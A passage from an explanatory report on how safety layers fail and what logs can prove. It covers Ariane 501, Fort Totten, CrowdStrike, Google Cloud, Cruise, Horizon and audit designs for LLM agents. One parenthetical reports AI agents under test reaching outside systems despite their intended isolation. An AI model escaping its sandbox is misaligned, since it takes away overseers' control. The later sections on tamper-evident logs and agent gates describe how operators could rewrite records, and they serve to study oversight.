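The DMV did order Waymo to stop driving on California freeways in November 2026, but over a different problem. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Crowded or damaged streets have continued to cause trouble. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a register of incidents, describes cars stuck after a firework display on 4 July 2026, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. A storm that November was forecast, unlike the substation fire, so Waymo had time to reduce its fleet in advance, and it then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* mentions two cars disabled or blocking traffic in San Francisco.

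### What trials can show that service can't, and the reverse

A trial lets engineers measure the effect of removing the safety layer. Hamilton and colleagues could test the same agent with and without its layer 100 times, which would not be possible with a fighter pilot. They also knew the number of attempts. For Auto GCAS, outsiders know the number of successes but not the number of attempts. For Waymo, they know of 7,000 successful crossings and 1,593 stops, but not the number of requests or the waiting times. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

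A trial tests only the faults that someone thought of. The TaxiNet team chose the wrong time of day as a fault to test because they expected light to matter. Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages, which were a kind of trial too. In December, more cars requested confirmation at once, and testing one car more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed that problem.

Service records can reveal such surprises, though often only after they have caused harm. They are also easier to misread, because people investigate dramatic events and overlook uneventful ones. An Auto GCAS record could support a failure rate only if it included every activation (even nuisance activations), the hours pilots flew with the system off, and every crash of an equipped aircraft.

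Some fleet hazards can be tested before a disaster happens. Waymo could send its remote-assistance centre several hundred simulated requests in a few minutes and measure the delay, without moving a car. Koopman has argued that, after the blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the company can handle an earthquake. This test would provide part of that proof, but an earthquake may also cut the phone network, leaving the cars unable to request remote assistance.

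## Accident and outage reports

Outsiders know little about the causes of most events in a service record, because the operator holds the data. After a serious accident, investigators can read the memory of a wrecked computer, test the faulty part and question the technicians who last worked on it. The five investigations below concern a rocket, a railway, a security program, a cloud service and a driverless car. In each case the layer was in place and running when it failed. (In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures of complete mediation instead, in which agents under test reached outside systems despite their intended isolation.)

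### Ariane 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket flew for the first time on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course at a height of 3,700 m, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and speed.

The units had identical hardware and software and ran in parallel. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the other. To support this switch, the specification required each unit to report any software exception (an error that interrupts a program), store the details in memory and shut down its processor. This fail-stop behaviour was meant to guarantee that the rocket never steered by a faulty unit.

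The flight went as follows:

1. Thirty seconds after lift-off, both units were still running an alignment routine that does useful work only while the rocket stands on the pad.
2. The routine tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an exception.
3. The standby unit shut down. The active unit, running the same code, shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
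4. The active unit sent diagnostic data in place of measurements. The main computer read them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters broke loose, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

The shutdown rule was based on the assumption that exceptions come from random hardware faults. If a chip fails in one unit, the other unit almost certainly still works, so switching over makes sense. A software fault stops both units, so β in the redundancy formula is 100%. The rule also needed a safe state to shut down into, and a rocket has none 30 seconds after lift-off. Restarting a unit wouldn't have helped, because the rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate in flight.

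The engineers had looked for this kind of fault and found seven variables whose conversion could cause an exception. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the processor was supposed to stay below 80% of its capacity, and they reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal speed, this had been true on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times faster, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the units' specification. The source code didn't refer to the reasoning, so an outside reviewer had little chance of noticing that it no longer applied.

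The alignment routine had no purpose in flight, even on Ariane 4. It kept running so that controllers could resume a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets could share software. The routine would have switched off about ten seconds after it caused the shutdown.

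A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models, which sent correct measurements throughout the flight and so couldn't reveal that a real unit would stop. The engineers chose models because they regarded the units as already qualified and their test signals weren't precise enough to check navigation. Lions and colleagues accept these reasons as technically valid but think the project took a definite risk, since the simulations were also supposed to show that the whole system worked together.

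The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) quotes the official cause as "specification and design errors" in the software of the rocket's inertial reference units. The supplier was following the specification when it made the units stop after any exception. Proving that the code met this part of the specification would not have prevented the explosion.

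The inquiry recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, putting trajectory data into specifications, and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. It also recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct, whereas the Ariane programme had assumed the opposite.

One recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* directly contradicts the shutdown rule by forbidding any sensor to stop sending "best-effort data". Following it would probably have saved Flight 501, because the number that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off and the units were otherwise healthy. It would help less with a broken gyroscope, whose data might be meaningless. Auto GCAS, the F-16 system described earlier, stays inactive after some failures for that reason. A sensor can instead send its data with a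 warning attached, but the main computer then needs a plan for when both sensors send warnings. Flight 501's computer evidently had no such plan, since it steered by diagnostic codes.

Determinism helped the investigators, who reproduced the shutdowns by feeding the flight's actual trajectory into the same software. The records were harder to get because the rocket could transmit the details of a failure only from whichever unit failed first. Searchers had to recover the other unit from 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna.

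### Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the driver of the moving train. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the control system was still ordering the moving train to travel at 55 mph when it hit the other.

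Metrorail divides its track into about 3,000 blocks, each with a circuit that detects trains. A transmitter at one end of the block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, it holds up a relay, and the control system treats the block as clear. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal. The relay then drops, and the control system treats the block as occupied and slows or stops the trains behind.

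A cut wire or a loss of power also makes the relay drop, so these faults delay trains but don't cause collisions. As a second safeguard, a train that receives no speed command stops. But the design is fail-safe only for faults that remove the signal, not for faults that imitate it.

Five days before the accident, a crew replaced a device that connects the circuit to the rails in a 738-foot block near the station. To get the circuit working, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that level, its amplifier produced stray pulses that reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks. The pulses had the right frequency and timing to pass for the real signal, so the relay could stay up with a train in the block.

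From then on, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. The system sends speed commands only to blocks that it registers as occupied, so each train lost its commands on entering the block and began to slow down. It then coasted into the next block, which detected it, and continued normally. The drivers didn't report this, because trains in traffic often lose their commands for a moment.

A train stayed undetected only if it stopped with its whole length inside the block. A six-car train is about 450 feet long, so its front had to stop within a stretch of roughly 290 feet. On 22 June, a driver following another train closely entered the block at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. When his speed commands disappeared, his train stopped entirely inside the block.

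The train behind had halted automatically. After 39 seconds its speed command returned to 55 mph, because the track ahead now appeared clear, and it accelerated. The driver applied the emergency brake when she saw the stationary train, but too late to prevent the collision, which came less than a minute after the command returned.

The second safeguard therefore helped to cause the accident. Stopping a train that has lost its commands is safe if the trains behind it receive a warning, but here the same fault that removed the commands also hid the train.

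### What became of the warnings at Fort Totten

The control centre's software was designed to raise an alarm when a circuit's reports made no sense. Each week it issued about 5,000 alarms for circuits that reported a train where there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that reported a clear block where there should have been a train. That is one alarm every 76 seconds on average. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms.

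Many of these circuits were flickering between "clear" and "occupied" with no train nearby. This set off both kinds of alarm in quick succession, so the transit authority had classified both as minor. If no controller responded to a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. It also created and removed more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week. If every sign of a train vanished from the display for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train without raising an alarm.

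These rules kept the screens readable, but they treated a miss, where an occupied block shows as clear, the same as a false block, where a clear block shows as occupied. A miss can kill passengers, while a false block delays them. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the danger among so many alarms.

People also raised warnings. The crew that replaced the part saw the circuit flicker, watched two trains go through and believed the circuit had detected both, but the recorded data show that it missed the first. They reported the flickering and went off duty. The maintenance desk opened a work order at 6.50 that morning, but nobody acted on it before the accident. The order had no incident ticket attached, so it never appeared on the list that managers reviewed. Technicians completed 48 other work orders in those five days, mostly for faults that prevented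 controllers from setting routes. One supervisor told the investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." Another crew noticed the flickering during routine maintenance. They didn't know about the work order, and they didn't report the problem because it stopped while they were investigating.

The authority had also received a much clearer warning in June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stationary trains, one after the other. The drivers behind saw them and braked, stopping an estimated 50 feet and 20 feet short by their own accounts. Technicians usually tested a circuit by laying a wire across the rails near one end of the block to imitate a train. Engineers found that a faulty circuit could pass this test and still fail when the wire was in the middle, so they issued a bulletin requiring a test there. Four years later, none of the technicians the investigators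 interviewed knew about the bulletin. When the investigators tried the test at Fort Totten after the accident, the circuit failed.

All this stemmed from a mistaken belief about possible faults. The manufacturer knew that its amplifiers could produce stray signals but considered them harmless. A 1980 study of how trains might collide did not cover faults inside the track circuits, and the maintenance instructions included no test that would have revealed the pulses.

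The system also calculated each speed command only from the current state of the blocks. A train can't leave a block without entering the next one, so a program that tracked trains could have inferred that the missing train was still there. But flickering circuits created 1,000 ghost trains a week, and a program that treated each one as real would have stopped many trains unnecessarily. The authority would have had to repair its worst circuits before using such a program.

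After the accident, the authority switched all its trains to manual driving, with the automatic speed limits still in force. It developed a test for the stray pulses and began searching its records twice a day for trains that the system had stopped detecting. The NTSB points out that this search finds a bad circuit only after the circuit has failed to detect a train, which is why the NTSB had urged the authority to analyse the data in real time. It also recommended removing all circuit modules of the affected generation, testing the remaining ones regularly and analysing every foreseeable fault that could prevent a train from being detected.

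### CrowdStrike

Falcon, a program made by the US security company CrowdStrike, watches computers for signs of attack and can block malicious software. CrowdStrike regularly sends it new detection rules. Another program, the Content Validator, checks each file of rules before it goes out and is meant to guarantee that Falcon can process it.

On 19 July 2024, the validator approved a file that crashed Windows computers, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes still disrupted hospitals and airlines.

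CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in a new type of rule, which the company introduced in February 2024 for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs that a rule could examine, but the code in Falcon supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm at first, because the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon didn't need to read that input. One rule in the July file required a specific value there. The validator checked the rule against the definition with 21 inputs and approved it. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed. Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed too.

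A validator can guarantee that a file is safe only if the program that reads the file can handle every file the validator accepts. CrowdStrike's validator accepted all files that were valid for 21 inputs, but Falcon could handle only those that worked with 20. Until July, every file that CrowdStrike sent happened to meet both conditions.

The same thing could happen to the transfer gate. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment of "1.000" euros. In Germany this means one thousand, but a program written in Britain might read it as one. If the gate reads it as one and the bank reads it as one thousand, the assistant can send a supplier ten such payments in a day, and the gate will record a total of €10 while €10,000 leaves the account. This can happen even when the cap, the running total and the comparison are all correct. The gate could avoid this by sending the bank the number it checked,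 in a format that allows only one reading, instead of passing on the original text.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, but never with a specific value in the 21st position. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard there, and the stress test used a rule designed to match every possible value. CrowdStrike had then released several real files without trouble. As in Ladkin and Littlewood's example of the maintenance mode, those successes were no evidence of how the software would behave under the one condition that hadn't occurred yet.

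Outside certification had a similar gap. Microsoft's driver certification programme tests each new version of Falcon with the rule files current at the time, but those files then change without a new certificate. They can stop a computer from starting, so they have the same effect on safety as code, although CrowdStrike describes them as configuration data.

The company's repairs came in several layers:

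- The software that builds Falcon now checks that the number of inputs in the definition matches the number in the code. This check found no other type of rule with the same fault.
- Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash the computer.
- The validator allows only a wildcard in the 21st position, which protects older copies of Falcon that still supply 20 inputs.
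- Tests of each type of rule now try a specific value in every position, and each new rule goes through testing of its own before release.
- New rules go to a small group of computers first, and CrowdStrike can withdraw them if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when to receive them.

Some of these repairs deal only with counting inputs. Releasing rules in stages is more general, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. However, a computer that gets new rules a day later is open to new attacks for a day longer. But even an hour's delay after the first small group would be enough to reveal a fault that crashes every affected machine at once.

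### Google Cloud

Eleven months later, a similar fault stopped a gate that checks requests to Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies. Before a service handles a request, the gate checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. Other companies' websites and applications depend on these checks.

Google added code for a new quota check at the end of May 2025. The code ran only if a certain kind of policy was present, so it did not run during its release. On 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the new code crashed in every region when it tried to read the missing values. With the check down, services rejected legitimate customer requests.

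The code failed because it assumed that the fields of a policy would never be empty. It also had no error handling and no switch for turning it on one region at a time. The engineers found the cause quickly, but in one large region so many copies of the checking program restarted together that they overloaded the database that held the policies, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Waymo's queue of cars had formed in much the same way.

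Google promised to separate the parts of the layer and make the check fail open. It also promised to roll out such data gradually, leaving time to test it.

A promise to fail open sounds like a step backwards for a safety layer, but it can be the right choice. Suppose that while the check is down, a fraction q of requests are ones it would have refused. Letting one of those through costs L on average, and refusing a legitimate request costs C. Failing open is then cheaper if

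qL < (1 − q)C

For a quota, the loss L from allowing a request that should have been refused is small. A customer who exceeds a limit for an hour uses some extra computing time, which the provider can bill for later. If 1% of requests are over quota, each of those costs the provider 10 cents, and each wrongful refusal costs a customer €1, then failing open costs an average of 0.1 cents per request and failing closed costs 99 cents.

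The result is different for permissions. If 1% of requests come from people with no right to the data, and each of those requests does €10,000 of damage when it succeeds, failing open costs an average of €100 per request, so the layer should refuse. A component that checks both quotas and permissions therefore needs a separate decision for each, which is a good reason to split it first.

The calculation also assumes that q stays the same when the check fails. An attacker who knows how to crash the check can do so and then send only forbidden requests, which brings q close to 1. An airline customer could try this on Reddy and colleagues' fail-open gates. A check should fail open only if outsiders can't trigger the failure, or if the worst they could do during it is tolerable.

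Failing open can also go unnoticed because nobody complains, a drawback Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions. If Google's quota checks had failed open, the quotas might have gone unenforced for weeks. The software therefore has to raise an alarm whenever it skips a check, and somebody has to read the alarms, which didn't happen at Fort Totten.

A better option than either is often to reject a policy with blank fields and keep using the last valid one, much as the checker in Mehmood and colleagues' design continues with its last safe plan. The old policy may be slightly out of date, so a customer who lost access five minutes ago might still get in. But nearly all other decisions would be correct, and the layer would still refuse most of what it should.

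### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car was supposed to pull over after a minor collision, as human drivers do, because a damaged car in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. After a serious collision, or any collision with a pedestrian, it was supposed to stay where it was. The design was meant to guarantee that the car would reach a safe state after any crash, and the software chose that state based on the type of collision.

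The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over was the correct response to a side impact, and the rest of the system carried it out. The classification depended on a perception system that used trained models to recognise and follow objects, and that system did not detect that a person was under the car.

This is the same problem as the missed lorry in the braking example, but here the error made a stationary car move. An audit of the rule alone would have found no fault.

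Whether the rule was correct is debatable. It was correct for the collision type it was given, but someone who writes a rule for moving a car after a crash can foresee that a person may be underneath and that the car's cameras and sensors have a poor view of that space. A default-deny rule would keep the car still unless something other than the original classification confirmed that the ground around and beneath the car was clear.

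Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision of this kind. This also means that more cars block traffic. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 minor collisions for every one that leaves a person under a car, and the software detects the person nine times out of ten. If the cars pull over whenever the software detects nobody, they will drag one person in about 10,000 collisions. Never pulling over would prevent that but leave 10,000 cars standing in traffic. Most people would accept that exchange, since a blocked lane is usually only a nuisance, but it is harder to accept if one of those cars is in front of a fire engine, as happened during the power cut in San Francisco.

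After a collision, a car could wait briefly while a remote employee looked at the camera images and decided whether it should move. This would leave fewer cars stationary. The employee might not be able to see under the car either, and would need to know that a pedestrian had been nearby. Still, these checks would be much easier to staff than confirmations at hundreds of dark junctions, because collisions are rare and don't usually happen all at once.

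### What accident reports leave uncounted

None of these investigations gives a failure rate. Investigators studied these five events because something went badly wrong, and they don't write similar reports when a layer works. The published accounts don't show how many faulty files CrowdStrike's validator had stopped before July 2024, or how many minor collisions ended with a Cruise car pulling over without causing further harm. Without those figures, we can't tell from the reports whether the layers prevented more harm than they caused.

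Accident counts also understate dangerous failures. At Fort Totten, the circuit missed nearly every train for five days, and only one collision followed. The circuit near Rosslyn had missed trains intermittently since at least 1988, when the records begin, without a collision. A safety layer can keep failing for years without an accident if an accident also requires some other condition, such as a train stopping in a particular 290 feet of track.

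The best figures in these reports come from surveys that followed the accidents. At the end of 2009, Metrorail's technicians tested 1,482 circuits for stray pulses. In 82 (5.5%), pulses from a transmitter were reaching a receiver, and in eight (0.5%) they were strong enough for the authority to require an adjustment. The survey measured how common the fault was in one network at one time. The count of eight depends on a threshold the authority set for itself, but the NTSB considered any module with such pulses an unacceptable risk.

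Accident reports give much stronger evidence about how an accident happened than about what would have prevented it. The Ariane investigators reproduced the shutdown in simulation, and the Fort Totten investigators showed that the track circuit failed to detect a wire laid across the rails. Such tests leave little doubt about what happened. Claims about prevention are weaker because investigators work backwards from a known outcome. The flickering circuit at Fort Totten was an obvious warning only in hindsight, because many circuits were flickering on the morning of 17 June 2009, and closing the track for each of them would have stopped much of the railway.

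Who writes a report also matters. Independent bodies investigated the rocket and railway accidents, and the NTSB criticised the manufacturer, the transit authority, its board and its regulators. CrowdStrike and Google explained their own failures in useful technical detail, including embarrassing mistakes, but a company reporting on itself chooses which questions to answer. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code but published its report before they had finished.

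## What logs and audits can establish

The investigators of the Ariane and Fort Totten accidents could reconstruct events because the equipment had kept records. Builders who call a safety layer auditable promise that outsiders will be able to do the same with its decisions. That promise combines five claims, and a log can meet some of them without meeting the others. For the transfer gate, the claims are:

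- Nobody has changed an entry since the gate wrote it.
- Nothing is missing, so every payment the assistant proposed has an entry.
- The entries are true. If one shows €300 going to a supplier, the supplier received €300.
- An auditor can rerun a decision and get the same verdict.
- Somebody reads the log and has the power to act on it.

Cryptographers have good methods for detecting altered entries. The same methods help only partly with missing entries and not at all with false ones.

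### Altered entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, the gate computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a clerk changes entry 500 from €3,000 to €300. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the clerk corrects that hash, entry 501 no longer matches its own hash, and so on to the end of the log.

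A clerk who alters a record in a hash chain can recompute a million later hashes in a few seconds, so the chain exposes the change only if someone out of the clerk's reach has a copy of a later hash from before the change. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate for agents' tool calls that links its records in a hash chain and signs each one with a secret key. A clerk without the key can't forge a record, but an operator who controls the key can rewrite the log and sign it again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a similar log and states that it offers no protection against an operator who can rewrite the store.

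Checking one entry against the latest hash in a chain requires recomputing every hash in between. A Merkle tree requires far fewer. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash covers the whole log. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the software supplies three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines these with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root.

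The proof that an entry belongs to the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a log of a million entries.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built on this principle and tested with 80 million events. The paper estimates that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one event was in the log, whereas the prototype needed 3 KB. Given yesterday's root and today's, a short proof can also show that today's log begins with exactly the entries that yesterday's contained. Auditors can therefore keep a few roots instead of a copy of the whole log.

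### Missing entries

A Merkle tree exposes a deleted entry only if an outsider already holds a root that covers it. If the gate never wrote an entry for an action, the hashes will still match. AEGIS doesn't cover calls that bypass its software, such as a script that contacts a service directly. Shah and Kathrotia also list unlogged channels as an open problem, along with attackers who flood the log with events.

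When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs, built as Merkle trees, in which anyone can look for false certificates.

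A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log and receives a signed promise that the log will include it within a fixed time. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without these promises, so an authority gains little by leaving a certificate out of the logs.

A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else, and both versions would pass the hash checks. Outsiders can detect this only by comparing the root hashes they have received.

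The company with the payment assistant could copy this arrangement. Its bank would accept a payment only with a receipt from a log that the company doesn't control, even if an employee made the payment through the bank's website. Suppliers could also check the log entries for payments to them. Refusals missing from the log would be harder to detect, because a refused proposal never reaches the bank.

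A complete log can still contain false statements. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. The public logs had recorded the certificate as intended, and Google found it by searching them for its own name.

### Horizon's archive

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to UK Post Office branches from around 2000. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. It prosecuted hundreds of them for crimes such as theft and false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence.

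Fujitsu archived the data that branch terminals recorded. Its employees testified that the software sealed each file with a checksum, a number computed from the file's contents, and checked the seal when someone retrieved the file. They said it also numbered the messages from each terminal, so that a gap would reveal a missing one.

These checks were evidence that nobody had changed the data after it reached the archive, but the prosecutors needed to show that money was missing from a branch.

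A log can be intact and still be inaccurate. In October 2015, a subpostmistress recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash to a small branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, using Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The screen didn't respond properly when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made it look as if £24,000 had disappeared. Four entries with valid seals and consecutive numbers would have passed every check on the archive, although the cash had arrived only once.

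In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that its successor still had a significant number of bugs. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In the older version, staff could insert a transaction that looked as if someone at the branch's counter had entered it, and a seal applied afterwards would protect that transaction in the same way as a real one.

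The subpostmasters had reason to look for faults but couldn't search the archive themselves. Fujitsu also kept a separate log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing during the litigation. The organisations that held these records had reasons not to look for faults.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams found, in the first volume of its report (July 2025), that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained throughout that system's life that its data was always accurate.

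### The presumption that computers work

Before 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. The courts then applied a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary.

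In *The Law Commission Presumption Concerning the Dependability of Computer Evidence* (2020), Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and Thomas argue that all large programs contain faults, many of which produce plausible wrong answers under rare conditions. They say the presumption that computer evidence is dependable misunderstands software, because the Commission relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from wrong data entry. A defendant who sees only the output has no practical way to find the evidence the law requires to rebut the presumption.

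Another problem with the presumption is that a system can be right about most entries and still be wrong about many of the disputed ones. Suppose that each month Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one branch out of 10,000, while theft causes a real one in two branches out of 10,000. Horizon is then right about 99.99% of branches, but a third of the large shortfalls are false, so if every large shortfall led to a prosecution, a third of the people accused would be innocent.

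The old rule had drawbacks too. If prosecutors had to prove that every till, telephone exchange and breath-testing machine was working, many simple cases would need an expert witness. A group of lawyers and engineers that included Ladkin and Littlewood suggested a compromise in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and its records of changes and security checks, and would have to prove more only if the disclosed material raised doubts.

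The presumption was still in force in 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence from January to April on whether to change it.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

Horizon was ordinary software, so engineers could in principle reproduce its faults by feeding it the same inputs with the same timing. A hosted language model's answers are harder to reproduce because the customer doesn't control everything that affects them.

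A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for each possible next token and usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. At a setting called zero temperature, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

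A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt because the server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among the processor cores, and therefore the order of the additions, which can slightly change the rounded result. If two tokens have almost the same score, this tiny difference can reverse their ranking. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts then diverge. Many engineers blamed cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because the calculations that produce a token normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

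The researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at zero temperature. Suiche reports in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that this produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. The researchers then replaced the routines for the affected calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *The Unseen Variable* reports that all 1,000 texts were then identical.

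The server as a whole is still deterministic, but its input includes other customers' requests, which a company can't record. Even a complete log of the company's own prompts therefore omits some of what determined the answer.

Fixing the order of additions can slow the server down, because some cores may sit idle when the batch is small. It also doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different chip or software version. An auditor who wants to rerun a model a year later needs the same weights, settings and software, and compatible hardware. Companies that run their own models can keep all of these, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to keep them.

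### Replaying the gate and replaying the model

An auditor can often avoid rerunning the model by treating its answers as recorded inputs. In the earlier example, a model reads scanned contracts, and the transfer gate uses its answers to determine which suppliers get a higher cap. If the log contains the model's answer ("under contract") and everything else the gate used, the auditor can replay the gate's decision exactly, even if the model would give a different answer today.

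This replay shows that the gate applied its rule correctly to the answer it received, but not that the supplier had a contract. The auditor has to read the scan to check that, so the company needs to keep the original document as well as the model's answer.

Rerunning the model tests whether it gave the recorded answer. If the new answer differs, the log may be false, or the batch size may have been different. With the modified routines and the same hardware and software, a mismatch would be much stronger evidence that something in the record is wrong.

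Neither kind of replay explains why the model answered as it did, and a model can misread a contract the same way every time. To learn what influenced the answer, the auditor can change one part of the input at a time, for instance by deleting a line in which the supplier describes itself as a "contract partner", and run the model again. Repeatability helps because otherwise a changed answer might come from rounding rather than the deletion. But each test covers only one document, and deleting one line may not reveal a mistake that several phrases caused together.

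A model's account of its own reasoning is a poor substitute for hard evidence. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such an account "soft evidence", because accepting it means trusting the model. Hard evidence is something a separate program can check, such as a test result or a court decision in an official database.

### A theorem about audit logs

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, June 2026) presents a proof about what the log of one agent design, Agentic Redux, contains. In this design, several agents each see part of a shared state and send proposed changes to a central checker. The checker is an ordinary program that takes one proposal at a time. It calculates the state that would result and tests it against a fixed list of rules. If the state passes every rule, the checker makes the change.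 At the first rule the state fails, the checker rejects the proposal or passes it to a person, depending on the rule.

The theorem on audit log integrity makes the following guarantees about every run, whatever the agents propose:

- Each decision adds exactly one entry, and no other step adds any.
- No step changes or removes an earlier entry.
- An approval entry contains the action and the time.
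- An entry for a rejection or a referral also names the rule that failed and gives the reason.

The proof treats the models' answers as a recorded sequence that the system reads, as in the replay of the transfer gate. Once that sequence is fixed, everything else is deterministic. A theorem that holds for every possible sequence therefore applies to any model.

Under Sterling's formal definition, the log entry for an approval contains neither the new state nor proof that all the rules hold, although the introduction says the log will contain both. An auditor can reconstruct them by starting from the initial state, applying the approved actions in order, and testing the rules again after each one. This works only if someone has kept the initial state and the exact code that was in use.

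The theorem guarantees that no step of the design changes an earlier log entry. It involves no hashes or signatures, so it doesn't protect against an administrator who opens the file and edits it. The theorem would combine well with a Merkle tree, which detects edits but can't ensure that the software writes an entry for every decision.

The theorem also doesn't cover badly chosen rules, the secrecy of the log, or what an agent read before it made a proposal, which the log entries don't include. In an extended version of the design, a person can approve a change that breaks the rules, as long as the decision goes into the log in the usual format.

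The theorem also does not establish whether information from outside is true. One of Sterling's examples is a system for announcing security flaws in software. A rule forbids publishing the details until the maker has released a fix or a deadline has passed. An agent watches the maker's announcements and proposes updates to the fix's recorded status. If it mistakes a test version for the final release, the checker will accept the update and then approve publication too early. The log will record each decision correctly, but attackers will learn about the flaw before a fix is released.

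Sterling states that a language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix, and that earlier versions of some proofs had errors, which Sterling caught. The central argument is short enough for a reader to check, because only three steps in the design write to the log and each adds one entry. Showing that the published program behaves like the mathematical design would take separate work. Sterling recommends adding another layer of monitoring because real software has bugs.

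### What agents' records contain

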